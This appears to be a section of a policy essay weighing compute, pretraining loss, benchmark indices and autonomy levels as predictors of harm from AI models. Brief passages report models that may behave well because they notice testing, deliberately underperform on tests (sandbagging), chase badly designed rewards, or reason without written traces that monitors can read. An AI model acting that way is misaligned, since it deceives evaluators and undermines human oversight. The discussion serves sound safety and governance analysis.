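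In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, credited rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many of the models had used far fewer than 10^26 operations and that outsiders usually guess too high. The fullest account of the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10^26. Kaplan wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic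 data as well as for the final run.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) considered the news very bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute, and pointed out that Anthropic's count includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that the models below 10^26 include Claude Opus 4.8.

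Even if Nesov is right, compute is a poor predictor. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.8 at 158, 29 points above Llama 3.1 405B, and a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP has at most 2.6 times that Llama model's compute. Within the Llama 3.1 family, more than fifty times the compute raised the score by 14 points.

### From prediction loss to capability

Loss already reflects most improvements in efficiency, so it might be a better predictor than compute. Companies rarely published it until November 22, 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave measurements going back to GPT-3.5. The measurements are of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded with the same kind of data for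 Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The scores below are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measured loss on its own text, so the losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
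| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores of three Claude models with the same loss differ by more than ten points, and those of GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

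Most of these differences come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to favour the behaviour that earned rewards. Developers used it to create reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

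Over longer periods the relation between loss and capability looks even looser. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's score rose from 126 to 153 over the same period. Then the pattern changed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up to match. (Some of the change in loss could be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that possibility, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.)

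Loss is a better predictor among models that went through similar later training. Among Anthropic's models, loss fell from 0.250 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. With one exception, each model with a lower loss also had a higher score. However, the gain in score was not proportional to the drop in loss. A drop of 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came with a gain of 4.7 points, while a drop of 0.006 between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came with a gain of only 2 points.

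There is also a mathematical reason why a lower loss need not mean better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always pick out the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on their confidence. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99 percent. Its loss is about 0.47, mostly from the answers it got wrong. Another model answers only 85 percent correctly but gives its choices a probability of 85 percent. This less accurate model has a lower loss, about 0.42.

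Users can also make a model more capable by using more compute each time they run it. Testers did this in the simulated network attack described earlier, where they allowed the model up to 100 million tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 100 million tokens would take a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B about 8 × 10^19 operations, roughly two millionths of the number Meta used to train Llama.

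Repetition alone can be enough when it is easy to recognise a success, as it is with a hacking tool that either opens the door or doesn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and the model has no chance of solving some problems. Still, the attacker's budget affects what the model can do because it limits the number of attempts, and no measurement of the model's training includes that budget.

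### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and agree not to cross each one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone would be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The case for perplexity is that it summarizes general ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before the later stages of training begin. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

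Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

This is a prediction that something important will happen at a certain loss, but it doesn't specify what. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, responded that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Unlike an explosive charge's yield, Pachocki's number isn't a basis for estimating damage; it marks a point beyond which the effects are unknown. There are decent reasons to stop at such a point, but they don't depend on knowing how much damage would follow from passing it.

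A shared limit would also require companies to measure their models the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove that difference, though the companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

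Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as the scores for o3 and GPT-4.5 show. It is also easy to distort, because a developer could make its loss look worse by changing the final phase of pretraining or adding other training objectives, with little or no effect on the finished product. This would cost the developer almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower capability score, it would have to sell a worse model or lie.

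Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who couldn't pretrain further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Kaplan's worries, that companies would use the pause to find better training methods.

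Anthropic's evidence comes from automated tests of four models that went through later training together. The scores below are for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, and lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
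| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with more pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, and could have behaved well for that reason. Pachocki, however, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but replies that the models used as monitors will also improve.

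The disagreement matters for any yield-to-damage function, whichever side is right. If the harm a model does on its own initiative depends on how it became capable, two models with the same capability score or the same loss can differ in how dangerous they are. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Radar Digital reports that he also wants independent evaluators working inside the companies.

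### From capability to harm

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), disputes two claims that a threshold depends on: that compute determines capability, and that capability determines risk.

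Cohere disputes the idea that compute determines capability, because cleaner data, distillation, later training and new model designs can each improve a model without a matching rise in compute. It adds that small models often beat much larger ones, as Llama 3 8B does Falcon-180B. The comparison is fair, but the two models differ less in compute than in size. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on over four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. A threshold set in operations therefore handles this case better than one set in parameters would.

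Cohere's argument about risk is the stronger one. A model's danger also depends on its training data, what its developer did to make it safer, and where people use it. The American order that introduced the 10^26 threshold partly allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently believed that an operation on genetic data could be a thousand times as worrying as one on ordinary text, but they had no measured relation between compute and harm from which to derive that ratio.

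Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. But they want to use it only as a first filter, to decide who must notify the government and test their models. Compute suits that purpose because it is easy to calculate before there is a model to test. The safeguards a model needs would then depend on its test results.

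They also give reasons to expect harm to rise roughly with capability. Many capabilities help attackers as well as everyone else. More capable models will also have more users, who will rely on them more heavily, so a failure will do more harm. Neither reason shows how steeply harm rises with capability.

This answers the charge that compute measures harm badly, because nobody was using it to measure harm. But setting a filter still requires some knowledge, because it has to be below the smallest amount of compute that could produce a dangerous model this year, and that amount falls as methods improve. Heim and Koessler expected the relation to weaken gradually and recommended updating the thresholds. The Anthropic disclosure suggests that 10^26 stopped working even as a filter for frontier models within about three years.

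In their reply, Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining compute, which has become harder to defend. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pretraining and that the later stages usually used about 1 percent as much compute, or 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. But they also cited estimates that those later stages could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pretraining compute would. A count of operations will therefore miss large improvements that take little additional compute.

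### Compute on the five tests

Compute does best on the requirement that regulators can measure it before harm occurs. Developers plan training runs in advance because chips are expensive, and outsiders can check how much compute a run used without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training at the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have kept 200,000 A100s busy for a week, and a data centre's owner would notice use on that scale. There is no standard counting method yet, and the drafters of the EU's law disagree with Heim and Koessler about whether to include training after pretraining. For pretraining alone, though, the counting error is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds.

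When the developer and its methods stay the same, more compute means more capability, and probably more harm if the danger comes from attackers. Across developers and years, models trained with less compute are often more capable, as happened with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. There is some evidence from four Anthropic models that more pretraining might even reduce the danger of a model causing harm by misbehaving on its own.

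Researchers know the shape and error of the relation only for loss. The Phi-4 comparison shows that compute can be off by a factor of about 45 as a measure of capability, even between models released within five months of each other. Nobody has fitted a curve for damage, so a regulator has no margin of error to quote. Nobody has assembled a record of AI operations and losses like the accident records behind the explosives makers' table, either.

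Compute also fails the requirement that its relation to harm hold across settings. A finished model's training compute is fixed, but the harm it causes can depend on how its developer releases it and whom it is used against.

Whether compute thresholds are hard to game depends on what counts as gaming. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will usually get a weaker model. They regard better algorithms as ordinary progress, not circumvention. Cohere warns that thresholds could reward developers for working around them. A developer can now do that by distilling a larger model or by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and it may have good commercial reasons for both. The owner of an explosives shed can't get under a limit without reducing the hazard, because half the dynamite releases half the energy.

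## Benchmark scores and capability indices as predictors of harm

Testing a finished model avoids the main problem with measuring compute, because test scores also reflect better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. But scores are hard to compare, because developers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark hard enough to separate this year's models is usually too hard for older ones to score anything. A model that gets 30 percent on research mathematics may well be better than one that gets 60 percent on school arithmetic. A regulator who wants to write one number into a rule therefore needs a common scale.

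### How an index puts different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73 percent if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent if it is two units above, and 27 percent if it is one unit below. The curve flattens at both ends because a test can't separate models that all fail it or all pass it.

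Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. A model scores 88 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one. The 88 percent score puts the model two units above the easy test, so its capability is 2. The 27 percent score puts it one unit below the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Because this model took both tests, models that took only one of them can go on the same scale.

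| Model (invented scores) | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model A | 73% | Not taken | 1 |
| Model B | Not taken | 50% | 3 |

The formula places Model B two units above Model A, although the two models answered none of the same questions. It also predicts how each model would score on the test it didn't take, about 12 percent for Model A on the hard test and about 95 percent for Model B on the easy one.

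Real scores are never this consistent, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

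Epoch AI rescales the index for publication, putting GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither the original scale nor the published one has a meaningful zero. GPT-5's score is 66 percent higher than GPT-4's on the original scale and 19 percent higher on the published one, so a rule that made harm proportional to the score would give different results for the same two models depending on the scale.

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounts for 71 percent of the variation in scores on average. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data in which Greg Burnham found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision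 and mathematics. Coding ability presumably matters more to a hacker than interpreting images, so two models with the same index score may not be equally useful for an attack.

The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. The method uses each model's average score on a benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and their tasks are often unrealistic.

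### Whether equal steps mean equal amounts

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has even equal intervals, like the degrees on a thermometer. Test scores can usually rank models, but they can't establish that one improvement was twice as big as another. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another would also require a scale with a true zero, such as kelvin. A pupil who gets six sums right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first is 50 percent better.

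In the formula, the size of each step depends on the shape of the curve σ, which the index's makers chose. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and that it fitted the data just as well. The curve accounted for 86.4 percent of the variation and the line for 86.8 percent. But the two give different step sizes. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 88 to 99 percent is 2.6 times as large as a rise from 27 to 50 percent under the curve, but less than half as large under the straight line.

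Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem for the index as a whole, since another reasonable curve would give broadly similar results. Models' ECI scores correlate with their ranks at about 0.97. The problem matters more when judging whether a particular model was a big advance.

Lewis worries more that people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones did, steady progress can look like acceleration. The fitting procedure can correct for steeper slopes, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. Lewis roughly estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which the new reasoning models excelled. This could explain some of the faster growth in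 index scores since 2024, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive because the index may have properly corrected for the steeper slopes.

Stricter test design could produce a real interval scale. In the Rasch model, a simpler version of item response theory, every question has the same slope, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. But the equal steps would be in the odds of answering test questions correctly. Lewis calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing", since the same improvement on exam questions about software could bring a large or a small improvement at writing software.

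The best reply is that a regulator can estimate damage without a scale that measures ability in equal steps. The explosives tables work even though damage to buildings isn't proportional to pressure. If researchers had records of the harm done by models scoring 130, 150 and 170, they could fit a curve to them, and a distorted scale would only change the curve's shape. The scale would only need to rank models correctly, as long as the relation between score and harm didn't change.

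Some evidence also suggests that the spacing of the scores isn't arbitrary. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through their capability scores accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, which are measured on a separate set of tasks. The median for individual benchmarks was 62 percent. Lewis suspects that the capability scores and time horizons share a distortion, because both join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones.

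This reply justifies using a table of past results, which nobody has yet compiled for AI harm, but not extrapolating beyond it. Rules for frontier models mostly apply to models that score higher than any with a track record, and predicting their harm depends on the spacing between scores, which Lewis says nobody has measured. Lewis allows that AI measurement might develop as temperature measurement did. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different sizes for a degree, and physicists improved their instruments and theory together until they had a scale that depended on neither liquid. Until something similar happens for AI, Lewis recommends arguing about specific risks in their own units, such as incidents and insurance premiums for cyberattacks.

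### A formula that doubles the danger every five points

In November 2026, a little-noticed LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), extrapolated from index scores to dollars of damage. Such explicit yield-to-damage functions are rare in this field. The post called on AI companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach a score of 205.

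The quarter comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's sources safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The score of 205 seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and the damage from what is arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Because five ECI points used to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon, ptd assumes that five points also double the danger. If L is the reference loss and S is the new score, then

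worst loss = L × 2^((S − 169) / 5)

A score of 205 is 36 points above 169, or 7.2 doublings at one doubling per 5 points. Since 2^7.2 is about 147, the worst attack would cost 147 times $3–6 billion, or roughly $440–880 billion. Chernobyl's cost falls in the middle of that range.

ptd calls the assumption about doubling "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and only needed a rough figure to choose a trigger for a commitment. It is still worth seeing which assumptions carry the result.

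| Assumption | Multiplier | Worst loss at a score of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| ptd's figures | 147 | $440–880 billion |
| Danger doubles every 4 points | 512 | $1.5–3.1 trillion |
| Danger doubles every 6 points | 64 | $190–380 billion |
| Danger doubles every 10 points | 12 | $36–73 billion |
| The model behind the reference loss scored 159 | 588 | $1.8–3.5 trillion |

The answer is most sensitive to the doubling interval, because the interval is in the exponent. An error of a factor of two in the reference loss changes the answer by the same factor, but doubling the interval from 5 points to 10 divides the answer by 12. Even the relation between ECI points and time horizon is uncertain enough to matter. In Ho and colleagues' fit, converted roughly into ECI points using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 points, which would raise the multiplier from 147 to about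 330.

ptd gives no evidence that danger doubles when the time horizon does. A model that can work for twice as long might double the expected harm from one kind of attack and add nothing to another.

The starting point is also unreliable. It is a single event, chosen because it was the worst, so the formula can estimate only the worst single attack, not the yearly total. The formula also attributes the whole loss to AI, though some of it might have happened anyway, and assumes that the loss should be matched to the best public model. If the attackers had used a model scoring ten points lower, the same reasoning would give a figure four times as high.

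Lewis's objection applies fully here. Suppose that danger had doubled every five points between 159 and 169. Squaring the scores would leave the models in the same order and hardly change their relative spacing within that range, so a rule of steady doublings on the squared scale would fit the same history. At 205, however, the squared scale gives 8.2 doublings beyond 169 instead of 7.2, and so about twice the danger. No data from models scoring 169 or less could show which scale to extend.

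Because the formula is explicit, it can at least be checked against past losses. If the strongest available model scored 129, as Llama 3.1 405B does, the formula implies that the worst AI attack should have cost about $12–23 million. It also implies that the worst loss should grow about sevenfold a year, since the highest score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year. A few years of decent records could show whether losses grow that fast.

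### Whether capability and danger rise together

The formula assumes that a generally more capable model is more dangerous. The most complete statistical evidence on this comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether benchmarks labelled as safety tests measured anything apart from general capability.

They collected results for 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A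 correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and −100 percent means the reverse. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5 percent.

In the results below, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
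| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81% |
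| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely track general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on ethics and truthfulness as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

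The rows for WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) matter more for predicting harm. Models with higher general capability tended to know more about weapons, and the correlation was about as strong as that between SAT and ACT scores. A general index could therefore stand in quite well for a test of hazardous knowledge, at least among these models. So could training compute, which correlated with the three WMDP scores at between −83 and −91 percent (negative because a higher score means less hazardous knowledge). The compute result dates from 2024, and the models in the sample had not gone through the heavy reinforcement learning that later separated compute from capability.

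These correlations use only the order of the models, so Lewis's objection doesn't apply to them. But they also can't provide a damage curve, because they would be the same whether the most capable model were slightly or enormously more dangerous than the others. Being able to answer questions about pathogens is also very different from being able to grow one.

A capability index also carries little information about how well a model's safeguards will hold. In the jailbreak result, the two were only weakly related, and more capable models tended to do slightly worse. This matters because much of the harm from a model that can explain how to make a weapon depends on whether it will explain it to a stranger.

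The fit of Ho and colleagues' later index supports the idea that one number captures most of the variation in benchmark results. The link between capability and bad conduct looks less settled. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic, but in tests of four models that Anthropic reported in December 2026, the larger models misbehaved less. The tests measured different behaviour, and Anthropic's covered only one company's models, so neither result refutes the other. Together, they make it hard to assume that a higher score means more harm of every kind.

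### Saturated, leaked and deliberately failed tests

Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Near the maximum, a few errors in the answer key could look like a real difference in capability, because on a test with a slope of 1, the formula counts a rise from 98 to 99 percent as equal to a rise from 50 to 67 percent.

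A perfect score is a bigger problem, because the formula reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability. Whoever fits the index may have to replace it with a slightly lower score, which is called clipping. If a model had taken just one test with a slope of 1, clipping its score to 99 percent would put its capability 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and clipping to 99.9 percent would put it 6.9 units above. An index based on many tests should move much less, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects Epoch's revised, Bayesian index. New benchmarks have the opposite problem, because hardly any model does well on them and the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty.

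A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out, which raises its score without raising its ability. Test makers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders have trouble checking whether the questions are any good.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers scores. A developer might train a model to fail certain questions, or a model might detect that it is being tested and underperform without the developer intending it. Developers had little reason to want low scores when scores served mainly as advertising, but a rule that attaches costly duties to high scores gives them one. Kaplan argues that a company would have to sell a worse model or lie to lower its capability score. That applies to general ability, which customers pay for, but few customers would notice if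 a model did badly on a test of hazardous virology.

The index offers a partial check, since it predicts how a model of a given capability should score on each benchmark. A model that does very well in biology generally but fails the questions about weapons deserves a closer look. The developer may simply have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, and researchers use WMDP to measure whether such attempts succeed. Testers can train the model further on the subject and see how quickly its score recovers. A quick recovery would mean that the removal was shallow or that the model had been holding back, and in either case the low score would not show what an attacker could get from the model.

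### Benchmark scores on the five tests

Regulators can get benchmark scores before a model is released, but not before it is trained. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes benchmarks as comparatively quick and cheap, and notes that developers may run them regularly while they build a model. A score taken halfway through development would give some warning.

More capable models tend to have more hazardous knowledge, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that compute predicts hazardous knowledge across different developers. It is less certain whether other kinds of harm rise or fall with capability. A general index can rank two models in the wrong order for a particular attack if one of them is unusually good at coding.

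Nobody has established how harm varies with benchmark scores, or the margin of error in that relation. ptd's formula specifies a relation, but modest changes to its assumptions move the multiplier from 12 to nearly 600. Ho and colleagues can estimate how well capability predicts a benchmark score because they have over a thousand scores to compare with their predictions, but no comparable dataset matches losses to the models involved.

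Like compute, a benchmark score doesn't measure who uses the model or how well their targets are defended, so the same score can correspond to different amounts of harm in different settings. Unlike training compute, scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the computing time allowed. Regulators could standardise those conditions for testing, but attackers could still use others that make the model more capable.

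It is fairly hard to lower a model's score on a broad index without damaging the product, and such an index is harder to game than pretraining loss. The small, specialised tests of dangerous knowledge, which bear most directly on catastrophic harm, are easier to game because a developer can make a model fail them at almost no commercial cost.

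## Autonomy levels and task length as predictors of harm

A capability score doesn't measure how much a model does without human direction. An AI agent, a model with tools to run code, send messages or spend money, can cause damage without a person carrying out any of the steps. Regulators might therefore use its autonomy as a measure of harm.

"Autonomy" can mean what a model can finish unaided, what its operator permits it to do, such as deleting files without asking, or how closely people supervise it in practice. Actual supervision can fall well short of the official procedure, for example if an employee approves every request unread. Only the ability to work unaided is a property of the model itself. One company can let a model run all night with full access to its servers, while another makes the same model ask before every change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*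 (2026) therefore treats autonomy as something the model, the user and the product's design create together, and concludes that pre-release tests can't fully capture it.

### Ranks of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request |
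| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

The levels are ordered categories. Level 4 involves the user less than Level 2, but nobody can say that it is twice as autonomous, let alone twice as dangerous. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the model's ability and the tools it can reach. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator could work unsupervised without harming anyone. They also criticise company safety policies that treat completing a task without help as a sign of danger. An agent that earns money entirely by itself poses similar risks to one that stops for approval, if giving that approval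 takes only one click.

The result of their proposed autonomy test, however, also depends on the agent's ability. Testers would run the agent on a benchmark without help and call it Level 5 if it reached a chosen pass mark. If it fell short, they would increase human involvement until it passed. An agent that solves 70 percent of the tasks alone would be Level 5 with a pass mark of 60 percent but a lower level with a pass mark of 80 percent, even though its design hadn't changed.

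*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) had earlier named its levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, shows how confusing it is to use the two together. In *Levels of AGI*, the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3, while in the later, user-based scale, the user is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. A law that mentioned "consultant-level" systems would need to specify the scale. The levels in *Levels of AGI* are also ordered categories.

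Mitchell and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about harm. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people rises as they hand over more control. There is good reason to expect this, since small errors can compound over many steps when no one is there to catch them. But they don't say how much the risk rises. They also rank systems by how much control people give up, and a ranking can't show whether the final move to full autonomy adds a little risk or most of it.

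*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, cites the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation as proof that autonomy scales can be a basis for regulation. It also recommends stricter controls at higher levels. The driving levels describe who is in charge, not how bad a crash will be. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout, and at Level 4 the car drives itself within set conditions. But a Level 4 shuttle crossing a campus at 15 mph has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy of an equally heavy Level 2 car at 75 mph. The levels are still useful for deciding who must supervise and who is liable, and autonomy levels for AI could serve the same purpose without predicting damage.

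### How METR turns autonomy into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs to do the task. The time horizon covers only what the model can do unaided.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI agent attempt each task several times and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

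p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, its odds of success are 4 to 1 (80 percent) on a one-hour task, 1 to 1 (50 percent) on a four-hour task and 1 to 4 (20 percent) on a 16-hour task. On the same curve, the model succeeds 99 percent of the time at tasks of about two and a half minutes, though METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

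The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed about a third.

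METR's measurements of task length have become much less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A regulator could not have said with any confidence whether that model was above or below a threshold of 8 hours, or one of 40. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

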